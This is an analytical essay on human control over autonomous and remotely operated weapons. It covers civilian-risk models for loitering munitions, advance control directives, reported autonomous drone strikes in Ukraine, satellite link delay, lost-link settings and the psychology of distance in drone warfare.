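Suppose the munition's crew checks the whole target area just before launch and sees no civilians, and the munition dives on the radar two hours later. A person walking at 5 km/h covers 10 km in that time, so someone who was 10 km from the radar at launch could be standing beside it by then. To rule this out, the crew would have to know about everyone on foot within 10 km of the radar, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the strike came one minute after the check, the distance would be 83 metres and the area about 0.02 square kilometres. The two-hour delay is 120 times as long, but the area to check is 14,400 times as large, because area grows with the square of distance.

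A simple model gives the chance that someone does arrive. Suppose that civilians enter the danger area at random, at an average rate of r per hour. Divide a delay of t hours into n short intervals. The chance of an arrival in any one interval is about rt/n, so the chance of no arrival in any of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one arrival is therefore:

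P = 1 − e^(−rt)

With r = 0.5, which means one arrival every two hours on average, the results are:

| Time since the check | Chance of at least one arrival |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.8% |
| 10 minutes | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 22% |
| 2 hours | 63% |

The rate is illustrative rather than based on battlefield data. Real civilians also don't arrive independently of one another. They travel in families, go to market in the morning and flee when shelling starts, and one bus can bring forty.

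The 63% is the chance that someone enters the area at some point during the two hours after the check, which is higher than the chance that a civilian is there when the munition strikes. If visitors stay for varying lengths of time, averaging 15 minutes, the chance that at least one is present exactly two hours after the check is about 12%. After one minute it is still about 0.8%, because hardly anyone who arrived has had time to leave. On this measure, a two-hour delay is about 15 times as risky as a one-minute delay in the same quiet place. If the visitors are refugees who stop there for the night, the two-hour figure goes back up to 63%.

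### Time, area and type of target

The same munition is much less dangerous to civilians over a desert than over a suburb. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) treats control over the context of an attack as one of five elements of human control, along with awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon to the target), predictability and accountability. In this framework, people who know the weapon and its surroundings can choose suitable limits, and those limits help them predict what the weapon will do. Van Diggelen and colleagues credit Kwik with identifying several legally relevant features of such weapons, including temporal variables, spatial dimensions and how much the environment changes.

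These three variables fit into the arrival formula. If k civilians arrive per square kilometre per hour, and the munition may strike anywhere in an area of a square kilometres, then r = ka and:

P = 1 − e^(−kat)

Here t is time, a is space, and k is how quickly the surroundings change. Because the formula multiplies them, halving the search area reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the search time. In practice this equivalence is only approximate, since one square kilometre may contain a village and the next only fields. But a commander who cannot shorten the search can still reduce the risk by limiting the search area.

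A long delay can add very little risk to civilians if they rarely enter the area. At a remote site where one civilian arrives every 200 hours on average (r = 0.005), the chance of an arrival within two hours is about 1%. At the busier site with r = 0.5, the chance reaches 1% after 72 seconds.

A narrow target type makes the weapon less likely to attack the wrong thing. Some facts about targets also last longer than others. An air-defence radar that was sending out a known military signal at noon will almost certainly still be a military objective at two o'clock, but a soldier may surrender or collapse from a wound within seconds, after which attacking that soldier is unlawful. The same two-hour search could therefore be defensible against radars in a desert and indefensible against "armed men" almost anywhere. A narrow target type does not protect civilians near the target, such as a family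 that has parked beside the radar. Only a shorter delay, a better choice of area or a chance to abort can protect them.

### Whether a decision made in advance is control

A commander who launches a munition has made a decision, perhaps a careful one. People disagree about whether that decision still counts as control an hour later, when nobody can change it.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the fullest argument that people can decide in advance. Devitt argues that being present during an attack often achieves little. An automatic defence against an incoming missile responds faster than a person can understand what is happening. An underwater vehicle crossing an ocean at a few knots leaves its supervisor with nothing to do for so long that their attention fails. A large swarm makes more decisions at once than anyone can follow. Training can somewhat speed up quick reactions,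 but not the slow, reflective reasoning that a serious moral decision requires. Devitt proposes that people do this reasoning beforehand, with time and expert advice, and record the result in an "advance control directive".

Devitt's proposed military directive is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. It would state what an autonomous system may do in circumstances its commanders will not be able to manage at the time. Before signing it, the people responsible would have to work with the system in development, simulations, exercises, trials and the theatre of operations, until they knew that it could identify lawful targets. Simulations would slow down a fast system so that they could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one so that they could see its behaviour as a whole. After an incident,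 investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive permitted.

The medical comparison shows that a person can make a binding decision about a future they will not be able to manage. It is weaker as a justification for attacks because a commander, unlike a patient, decides what will happen to other people, who have not agreed to it. A patient's directive also usually reaches a doctor, who can see the patient and notice if the circumstances are not the ones the patient had in mind, but a munition has no equivalent of the doctor. Devitt offers the comparison to encourage creative thinking about the problem and leaves the legal mechanism for later work.

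Existing weapons provide a more practical argument. Devitt notes that armed forces have used software to control weapons for more than 40 years. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, and Horowitz and Scharre counted a pilot's launch of a homing missile beyond visual range as meaningful human control. Shells and air-to-air missiles arrive within seconds or minutes, but cruise missiles may take more than an hour to reach a distant building. If commanders have control over such an attack, a long delay cannot by itself rule out control. The more important difference is that the cruise missile's commander knows which building it will hit and that the building will not move, whereas the munition's commander knows only what kind of object it will hit and roughly where.

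The main objection to advance decisions is that the facts that made the attack lawful may change. For example, civilians may enter the area, or a person's status may change before the weapon strikes (Outlook India, 2026). The rule of precautions can oblige an attacker to cancel an attack when such a change becomes apparent, but after launching a munition without a link, the crew can neither learn of the change nor cancel the attack. The same rule also covers the choice of weapon, so a commander who could have used one with a link has to explain why they chose one without. This holds even if, as a defender of the weapon may argue, nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

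A directive can allow for some changes by including conditions. It might forbid attacks after 13:00, when a school closes, or require the weapon to break off its attack if the radar moves into a town. These conditions work only for changes that someone foresaw and that the weapon can detect. A munition that senses only radar signals cannot detect a car parked beside the radar, whatever its instructions.

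Devitt reports that the ICRC wants effective human supervision of autonomous weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation. Her argument about speed is a good reply for missile defence, where it would be pointless to require a person to intervene within a fraction of a second. It is less convincing for the anti-radar munition, because two hours is long enough for a person to step in. Nobody would have to watch a screen constantly if the munition could send an alert when it found a radar. Devitt's own example of the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel, works similarly. It travels by itself, and people take over by remote control when it needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision. A munition without a link may be cheaper, or harder to jam and detect, but those are reasons for giving up control and do not show that the crew still has it.

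Writers also disagree about who would answer for a mistake. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once jamming cuts off contact with a drone, only the instructions it received before launch matter for liability. The people who gave those instructions never saw the object it struck. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. He acknowledges the opposing view that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible for the consequences and for the precautions taken beforehand.

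A directive could strengthen that opposing view by recording who authorised the weapon and on what assumptions. However, it would establish responsibility for the launch, not control during the attack. Devitt seems to accept this, since she moves from "meaningful human control" to "meaningful human command", which does not require constant direct control. She proposes a method for developing directives but does not set the legal or operational limits for any weapon, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for the method to work.

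Deciding on an attack in advance can give a person control over it to the extent that they can predict, when they decide, what the weapon will strike and what will be near it. A commander may be able to predict nearly everything that matters about a cruise missile strike on an isolated bunker, but much less about an attack by a munition that can search a populated area for up to two hours, however carefully they deliberate.

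### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that software on the drone had chosen its final target. According to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the investigation, Ukrainian specialists believe an operator programmed the drone, a fixed-wing Molniya, to fly to the petrol station. As it approached, the software was to pick out an object it recognised, such as a propane tank. On this account, people chose the site, but nobody piloted the drone there or confirmed the aim point.

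The claims about the strike rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nobody could control the drone after launch | Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for an operator's signals, and air defence officials said that none of the half-dozen drones in the group emitted radio signals |
| Software could choose the aim point | Ukrainian experts read the unencrypted code and said that it showed which kinds of object the drone would attack |
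| The onboard computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin | Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were |
| The intended target was a propane tank | Ukrainian specialists inferred this from the code and the site |

The reporters did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting. The computer is weak evidence of autonomy because it costs a few hundred dollars and can also run software that follows a target a person has already selected. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* describes the missing antennas and the computer together as only one indication of autonomy. Some drones need no radio because they receive commands through a long optical fibre, but the reported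 finds include no fibre or spool. The code is the most important evidence that the drone selected its own target, but outsiders have only the Ukrainian experts' account of it.

If these findings are correct, the last human decision was the launch or the programming before it, and the abort window was zero. None of the accounts gives the flight time, so the decision-to-strike time is unknown.

The strike is a poor example of software choosing the wrong target, because the drone never reached a target. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. A pilot with a video link might have steered around the building or crashed the drone somewhere emptier, but might also have hit the propane tanks and killed more people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz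 correctly writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but they also selected a petrol station in a city. That choice needs a legal justification whether a person or the software picked the tank.

Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse such drones' image recognition. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a target profile set in advance, because the enemy has a strong incentive to make that profile out of date, and a drone that fails to recognize its target may hit something else.

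### The reported test near Bakhmut

The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian test is much thinner. In June 2026, New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that two years earlier a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a mode he called "Terminator". HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* recounts from the interview that they flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes, then began to search for and attack targets. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian account, adds that the operators saw no video and could not intervene.

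*Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the technology, as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." He had a commercial interest in making it sound effective, and he had not supervised the test. No recording shows the drones attacking anyone. The unit later sent piloted drones, which found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The unit concluded that the quadcopters had killed the soldiers, but the area was heavily contested and something else could have killed them.

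According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed the test and has a reason not to, since Ukraine's defence ministry bars full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy said nobody had used the system more widely, and that officials and manufacturers were discussing whether to relax the rule. An officer from another unit, who had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always kept an operator in the loop. Some later accounts leave out the uncertainty. Glavcom writes that the follow-up flights confirmed the deaths, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz states as fact that the drones killed at least two combatants.

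Small Wars Journal points out that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators will struggle to establish whether an attack was lawful. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian experts could read the code only because it was unencrypted and enough of the hardware had survived. The public has Kokhanovskyy's account of the Bakhmut test but no wreckage to compare it with.

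If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, only the ten-minute flight separated the last human decision from the start of the search. At the illustrative rate of one civilian arrival every two hours, the chance of an arrival in that time would be about 8%, compared with 63% over the anti-radar munition's full two hours. But the munition searches for one radar signature, while he said the quadcopters would kill everything they saw. Even in a short search, they could kill a soldier who was trying to surrender, and nobody in the unit would see it.

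## Judging how far away the operator is

One weapon's crew can be physically closer to an attack than another's and still know far less about it. The crew of a Reaper drone, the usual symbol of killing at a distance, can sit thousands of kilometres from the people it attacks, but it may watch one person for days before it fires. The crew of an anti-radar munition works beside the launcher, usually much closer to the fighting, but never sees what the munition hits.

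In van Diggelen and colleagues' study, the experts who raised operator distance meant the distance between the operator and the machine. A reviewer should record that distance, the distance to the target, the delay and quality of the link, and the psychological distance, which is how near the operator feels to the people the weapon may kill. The table gives typical values for the four systems.

| System | Operator to system | Operator to target | Link | What the operator sees |
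|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper flown from home | Thousands of km | Thousands of km | Satellite, with a noticeable delay | Live video, sometimes for weeks |
| Short-range attack drone on a radio link | Metres at launch, then several km | Several km | Radio, with little delay but open to jamming | Live video until the link breaks or the drone hits |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | Metres at launch, then up to the munition's range | Up to the munition's range | None after launch | Nothing after launch |
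| Self-spreading cyber-attack agent | Nobody operates it after release | Anywhere | None after release | Nothing, unless other sources report the damage |

Jeangène Vilmer (2021), in *Not so remote drone warfare*, divides the last kind of distance into perceptual and epistemic distance. Perceptual distance is how far away events seem to the operator. An American officer quoted in the paper described himself as 18 inches from a soldier under fire, which was the distance to his screen. Epistemic distance is how little the operator knows about the other person. A soldier in a trench may know nothing about an enemy 50 metres away, while a drone crew that has followed a man for weeks knows his family and daily routine.

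The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, writing in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons mini-series*, adds causal distance, the number of steps and people between a decision and the strike. He thinks physical distance has no legal importance in itself, provided the attack respects distinction, proportionality and precautions. After a crime, a long causal chain can be a legal problem because each person may have contributed too little for a court to hold anyone responsible.

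Physical distance also depends on where an air force puts its crews. The US Air Force flies many Reaper missions from the United States, and the RAF squadron that flew Britain's Reapers until 2025 was based at Waddington, in England. France was flying its Reapers from an air base in Niger when Jeangène Vilmer interviewed their crews in 2020. It had successfully tested controlling them from France in 2014 but decided against it. Four people share the French cockpit: the pilot, the sensor operator, an intelligence officer and an image analyst. In American practice, people in these roles work in three places, sometimes on different continents. The French crews thought that sitting together made it easier to challenge one another, and that living in the region helped them recognise ordinary behaviour on screen. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the aircraft type alone how far away the crew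 is or how far apart its members are.

### The delay on a satellite link

Satellite-linked aircraft have usually relied on geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator at a height of about 35,786 km. A pilot's command travels up to the satellite and down to the aircraft. The picture that shows the result has to make the same journey in reverse, so the signals cover the height four times:

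4 × 35,786 km ≈ 143,000 km

143,000 km ÷ 300,000 km/s ≈ 0.48 seconds

Actual delays are longer than this minimum because satellites are rarely straight overhead and equipment at both ends needs time to compress, encrypt and display the video. The crew's distance adds little, since light crosses 10,000 km of optical cable in about 0.05 seconds. A crew 300 km from the target that uses a geostationary satellite therefore has nearly the same delay as a crew on another continent. To avoid most of the delay, the crew must be close enough for a direct radio link.

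Thirtyacre (2022), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, puts the actual delay at 0.25 to 1 second each way, or 0.5 to 2 seconds in total. The range comes from a 2005 Dutch report and is not specific to the Reaper. An older item in Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a squadron commander giving a six-second satellite delay for the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor. He may have included something that Thirtyacre left out, or overstated the delay. The difference is large enough that a reviewer should ask for a measurement on the actual link.

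| Total delay | Car at 60 km/h moves | Attack drone at 100 km/h moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 seconds | 8 m | 13 m |
| 2 seconds | 33 m | 56 m |
| 6 seconds | 100 m | 167 m |

Delay shortens the part of an abort window that a crew can use. A crew guiding the Reaper's laser-guided missile might need 3 seconds to notice a child near the target and decide to stop, and the missile might need 5 seconds to steer clear once the laser spot moves. With a total delay of 2 seconds, the crew could save the child only if the child appeared at least 10 seconds before impact. With no delay, the limit would be 8 seconds, so a faster link could gain the crew at most 2 seconds.

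Picture quality can matter as much as delay. *Human factors issues in UAV platform and sensor control*, a summary of research at the Dutch institute TNO, reports that a restricted data link can leave operators with coarse images, a low update rate and a small field of view. These faults can compound the effects of delay. If a zoomed-in picture covers 40 metres of road, a car in the middle is 20 metres from the edge. At 60 km/h, with a total delay of 2 seconds, the car would leave that stretch of road before a command based on the picture took effect.

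### Why local crews or autopilots land the aircraft

A two-second delay is tolerable when an aircraft circles high above a village, but dangerous close to a runway. A pilot who sees a wing dip corrects it, sees no response, and corrects again. By the time the video shows the response, both corrections have taken effect and the aircraft has rolled too far the other way.

Thirtyacre measured this problem in simulated dogfights. Twenty-nine fighter pilots each flew 12 engagements, with six levels of delay (including none) and two starting positions. He scored their position from −1, directly in front of the enemy, to 1, directly behind. In the high-speed fights, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by 0.406, which would put a pilot in an even fight into serious trouble. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more they also struggled to control their speed.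 Delays of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 second produced about the same scores in the high-speed fights, so the harm did not grow steadily with delay. Reapers are not built for dogfights, so these scores are of little use for judging a strike on a building, but overcorrection is the danger near a runway.

The US Air Force's older solution was to station a second crew near the runway. This crew took off by direct radio link, handed the aircraft to a crew in the United States, and took it back for landing. A Predator pilot told AFCENT, the American air command for the Middle East, that the satellite delay was "not optimal" for take-off and recovery. Munguia's *SLR*, an Air Force article named after "satellite launch and recovery", describes the newer solution, in which an autopilot handles take-off and landing while a distant crew supervises. Students have since landed two Reapers in North Dakota this way,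 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

Munguia writes that the crew can intervene "immediately" if something goes wrong, although the satellite delay still applies. Most Reaper crews had also never launched or landed the aircraft when she wrote, so they could be supervising a manoeuvre they have seldom or never flown by hand.

Satellites in low orbit could remove much of the delay. One at a height of 550 km, typical of the Starlink network, would shorten the signal's four trips up and down to a total of 2,200 km, which takes less than 0.01 seconds, though routers and ground stations add more. GA-ASI's *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* reports that in early tests on the Reaper, which the company makes, such a link "significantly" reduced delay, and that crews could use it in every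 phase of flight, but it gives no figure for the reduction.

### When the link fails

Somebody has to decide beforehand what a weapon will do when it stops receiving commands. There are four main possibilities.

| Behaviour | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The crew can use the aircraft again | It may lead the enemy to the launch site, or get lost if satellite navigation fails too |
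| Circle and wait | The crew may regain control | It uses up fuel and is exposed to air defences |
| Land or crash | No attack takes place | It may fall on someone, or the enemy may recover it |
| Continue the attack | Jamming cannot save the target | Nobody can stop the strike if civilians appear |

When its link fails, a large aircraft such as the Reaper can fly a stored route home, so software takes over the navigation but a person still decides whether to fire. Letting a weapon continue its attack gives up much more human control. If the operator has already chosen a particular vehicle, the weapon is still semi-autonomous, but the operator can no longer stop the attack. If the software is also allowed to search for a new target after the link fails, the weapon becomes autonomous under both the American and ICRC definitions. In either case, an enemy who jams the link determines when the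 operator loses control.

Suppose an army sends out 100 attack drones, each with a target that an operator has approved, and jamming cuts 40 of the links during the final approach. If the drones are set to break off when they lose the link, the army loses 40 strikes. If they are set to continue, it gets most of those strikes, but nobody can abort them. The army could still truthfully say that a person had approved every attack and that operators normally had a veto. A reviewer who tested the drones without jamming would find that the veto worked every time. Reviewers therefore need to cut the link at each stage of a test flight and find out who can change the lost-link setting in the field.

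Distance and autonomy are connected because an army that relies on a fragile link to a distant operator has a standing reason to let software do more. Delay in the link led the Air Force to automate landing, and jamming has encouraged drone makers to automate the final approach to the target.

### Where Ukraine's drone pilots sit

Jeangène Vilmer points out that the vast majority of drones used in armed conflict are radio-controlled and have a limited range, so their crews have to be on or near the battlefield, not on another continent. In Ukraine this has become extremely dangerous. According to Večernji list's *Imaju oko 5.000 ljudi i ogromne financijske resurse*, a Croatian summary of a Financial Times report, pilots who depend on radio can be no more than a few kilometres from the front line. They also need a clear line to their receivers, which helps the enemy work out where to look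 for them.

Rubicon, a Russian unit of about 5,000 people, specialises in finding operators. It hunts them up to 10 km behind the front, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Situace se otočila. Rusové nasadili obávanou speciální jednotku a likvidují operátory*, which draws on the same newspaper's analysis. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. The article does not name the brigade or give the number of operators, so the figure is evidence of severe losses in one unit but cannot be used to estimate average losses.

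A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin cable behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam or trace. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The operator keeps control until impact, without handing the final approach to software. But the cable's length limits how far away the operator can be, and the cable can snag or break.

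Satellite links let operators work from much farther away. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in April 2026 that pilots in Kyiv, Lviv or even abroad could now fly interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air. *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* (Pakhnyuk, 2026) reports his claim that they had shot down targets from "hundreds and thousands of kilometers" away. The manufacturer Wild Hornets says one of its operators flew an interceptor by remote control over 2,000 km. Fedorov and Wild Hornets both had reason to publicise the technology. Intercepting a drone also demands less moral judgment than attacking a person.

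A similar system already exists for attack drones. InternetUA's *Вбивати ворога на відстані* (2026) describes how five soldiers in a Ukrainian assault regiment reprogrammed an ordinary Wi-Fi router to control cheap drones through Starlink. The regiment claims more than a hundred successful combat uses, including strikes and supply deliveries. The longer delay of a geostationary satellite would make such a system hard to use.

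Some of a drone's crew must stay near the front even when its pilot works from far away. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that ground teams still have to fit the explosives and carry the drone out of the bunker. These teams prepare the weapon but do not choose its target. UNIAN's *Дрон у небі, а пілот – у Львові чи за кордоном*, which relays his interview with Business Insider, adds that units move operators back where they can, even if doing so somewhat reduces their capabilities.

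Fedorov has said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". The Cipher Brief describes two stages, in which operators would first work from anywhere in the country and drones would eventually become fully autonomous. Both stages would protect pilots. But a pilot in Lviv may have the same picture and abort command as one in a trench, while a fully autonomous drone has no pilot to use them. A government that justifies full autonomy by the deaths of its drone crews therefore also has to explain why a longer or more secure link would not protect them well enough.

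### When someone else owns the link

Operators who control weapons through a commercial satellite network depend on the company that runs it. A well-known example is from 2022, when Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet off Crimea. *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) retells the story from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns Starlink. In his account, the drones lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore without exploding.

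What Musk did is disputed. In an early published extract from the biography, Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea. Musk replied that Starlink had not been active there and that he had refused a request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected his account, saying the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues follow the later version, in which Musk told his engineers not to turn the network on, but still describe the effect as a loss of human control.

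In the first version, a company took control away during an attack. In the second, the operators never had control near the target and did not know it, though they might have learned this from a coverage map. In both, a company decided where the armed forces could control their weapons, and they could not overrule it. If their makers had programmed the drones to continue without a link, they might have reached the fleet with nobody able to call them back.

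Ukraine still has this problem. The Kyiv Independent's *'Over 30 killed'* reported in late November 2026 that unexplained restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, were threatening Ukrainian strikes far behind Russian lines. A reviewer of any satellite-linked weapon should find out who can restrict the service, in which areas, and whether operators would get any warning.

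### Whether distance makes killing easier

Dave Grossman, a former American officer, argued in *On Killing* that people have a natural resistance to killing, which weakens with distance. On this view, it is harder to kill someone with a knife than with a rifle, harder with a rifle than from a bomber, and should be easiest with a drone flown from another continent.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, published in 1965, are the classic evidence that the victim's closeness matters. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received none. Milgram tested 40 men in each of four conditions.

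| Where the learner was | Participants who gave the maximum shock |
|---|---|
| In another room, heard only pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| In another room, with audible protests | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| In the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| In the same room, with the participant forcing the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Hearing the learner's protests barely reduced obedience, but being in the same room as him reduced it substantially. None of the four conditions resembles the situation of a Reaper crew, which sees its target clearly but is never near it. The first is closer to that of an artillery crew or the crew of an anti-radar munition. Milgram also varied the distance between participants and the person giving the orders. When the experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone, only 9 of 40 participants continued to the maximum shock. A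 drone crew that is far from its target but has a commander in the room, or on a constant audio link, may therefore be under strong pressure to obey.

Later researchers have mostly repeated only the safer part of the procedure. Jerry Burger, in the United States, stopped participants at 150 volts and reported in 2009 that 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% at that point in Milgram's version. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues, in Poland, found in 2017 that 72 of 80 participants went as far as they were allowed. Neither study varied the learner's distance, so they support Milgram's finding about obedience more than his finding about proximity. In 2014, however, Nick Haslam and colleagues reanalyzed 21 of Milgram's conditions and linked obedience to the participant's distance from both the learner and the experimenter.

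Experiments with insects resemble remote-controlled killing more closely. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues reported in 2017 that people who believed they were operating a machine that killed ladybirds chose to kill more when operating it remotely than when in the same room. This design isolates the effect of remoteness better than a comparison of soldiers can, because the task is otherwise the same. But squeamishness about crushing an insect is a weak substitute for reluctance to kill a person, and the participants faced no enemy, had no orders under the law of war and had not spent weeks watching a target.

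Jeangène Vilmer objects to Grossman by citing atrocities committed at close range. Killers in the Rwandan genocide mostly used machetes, and American marines shot 24 unarmed Iraqis in Haditha in 2005. These cases show that closeness does not reliably prevent killing, but not that it has no effect, since some people may have refused or held back. His comparison between aircraft is more useful. A French fighter pilot described people on the ground as little black dots and said he never saw the dead, whereas drone crews often stay to count the bodies after a strike. Distance therefore does much less to help a drone crew forget that its targets are people, even though the crew may be farther away than the fighter pilot.

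Pilots give conflicting accounts. In Kyiv Independent's *'You try not to look at the face'*, a former Ukrainian pilot, Dmytro Havinskyi, says that he avoided looking at soldiers' faces before killing them. He had also served in the infantry, and found that the video made killing easier to process. Another former pilot, Serhii, who believed he had killed about 130 people, thought his work was easier than an infantry soldier's because the screen kept out the smells and screams. Censor.NET's *"Khartiia" drone operators attempt to eliminate up to 50,000 occupiers per month*, which relays The Times, reports that one volunteer with the Khartiia brigade called killing "the easiest thing in the world" and another said he had felt nothing after his first kill.

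These Ukrainian pilots worked far closer to their targets than an American Reaper crew does, so their testimony cannot show how being thousands of kilometres away affects a person. It does suggest that a screen can create psychological distance at short range. Some of their attitudes may also come from the war itself. They were fighting an invader, and Ukraine rewards units for each verified kill with points they can exchange for drones and other equipment (Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). Such an incentive could make killing easier for a pilot at any distance.

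### Stress among drone crews

Defenders of drones often cite crews' mental health problems as proof that the crews are not detached. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and reported in 2014 that 4.3% had symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18% of military personnel returning from deployment. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 American drone pilots with those of more than 5,000 pilots of crewed aircraft. They found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups after adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments.

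Medical records and surveys can both miss cases. Pilots who seek treatment risk losing permission to fly, so medical records may understate the problem among both drone pilots and crewed-aircraft pilots. Survey results depend on who replies and how honestly. Peter Lee, a British professor who has studied Reaper crews, told the Kyiv Independent that trauma can appear years later, which a survey of serving operators would not catch. Shift work and long hours also wear crews down, whether or not they fire a missile.

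The figures nevertheless contradict the idea that drone crews treat the work as a video game. Jeangène Vilmer quotes an American who broke down two weeks after a strike, thinking about the dead man's child growing up without a father. Mindell's *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) also describes Predator operators who felt present on the battlefield.

However, stress is a poor measure of restraint, because an operator can find it easy to fire and suffer afterwards, or feel strong reluctance beforehand and recover quickly. To find out whether distance changes decisions, researchers would need to compare how often remote and nearby crews decline to fire in similar circumstances. Neither the survey nor the medical records contain that comparison.

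### The arguments over remote warfare

Some critics object more to the one-sided risk than to any emotional numbness in the crew. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* draws on the legal scholar Paul Kahn, who argues that soldiers may kill each other because each is in danger from the other. If one side faces no danger, its claim to self-defence is much weaker. The article acknowledges that surveillance can create intimacy between an operator and a target, but distinguishes this from living through combat. It also warns that attacks by an enemy they cannot reach can leave people feeling helpless and wronged, encourage terrorism and prolong a war. Leveringhaus adds that shared vulnerability has produced informal restraint, such as soldiers' reluctance to shoot an enemy who is bathing. Such customs may not survive if one side is never in danger.

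Defenders of drones reply that armies have always tried to attack from out of the enemy's reach. Critics called archers and crossbowmen cowards long before drones existed, and humanitarian law has never required combatants to face equal risk. A government also has a duty to protect its own soldiers. Jeangène Vilmer argues that drones should be compared with what an army would otherwise use, often a fighter jet or a cruise missile whose crew sees less. A drone crew that is not under fire can also wait, look again and let a doubtful target go. This advantage shrinks when the crew is supporting troops under fire, because those troops may die while it waits.

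Jeangène Vilmer's evidence comes largely from serving French crews, who had reason to defend their work, and he belonged to a research institute of the French defence ministry. But his historical point seriously weakens the argument from mutual risk, which would also condemn artillery and high-altitude bombing. The war in Ukraine also weakens it, since many drone pilots there are in as much danger as the people they attack. The political objection is harder to answer. If safe crews make it easier for a government to start or continue a war, that would remain true even if a Reaper had perfect video and no delay. A weapons reviewer cannot correct this by improving the link, and a legislature that authorises the use of force is better placed to address it.

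## Judging whether the system is physical or virtual

"Embodiment" has two meanings in research on remotely operated systems. In van Diggelen and colleagues' study, it distinguishes physical systems from software. Robotics researchers also use it for an operator's feeling of being inside the machine, which goggles and body-motion controls can strengthen. A weapons reviewer needs the first meaning more often, because a physical body limits what a weapon can do even when its software fails. A system that is only software has few such limits unless its makers program them in.

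### What a body limits

Suppose an anti-radar munition has a serious software fault and attacks whatever it detects, and its crew can no longer contact it. If it can fly at 180 km/h for two hours, it still cannot hit anything more than about 360 km from its launcher. It has one warhead, so it can make only one attack, and it comes down when its fuel runs out. Air defence crews may also see it and shoot it down.

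A program uses no fuel, and its reach depends more on connections between computers than on distance. A self-spreading program also copies itself, so its makers only have to build it once. If it starts as one copy and each copy infects one more computer every day, there are 2ⁿ copies after n days, or 1,024 after 10 days and 131,072 after 17. A real program spreads more slowly as it runs out of vulnerable computers.

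| What limits a physical weapon | What changes for software | What to ask instead |
|---|---|---|
| Range from the launch point | It can go wherever computers connect or people carry USB drives | Which machines can it run on, and how does it get from one to another? |
| Fuel or battery | It can stay active as long as the machine works | When does it expire, and does the expiry date cover every part of it? |
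| One warhead for each attack | It can copy itself and attack repeatedly | What triggers the damage, and what stops the copying? |
| Flying speed | It can cross a network in seconds or wait for years | Can a person respond before it spreads or acts? |
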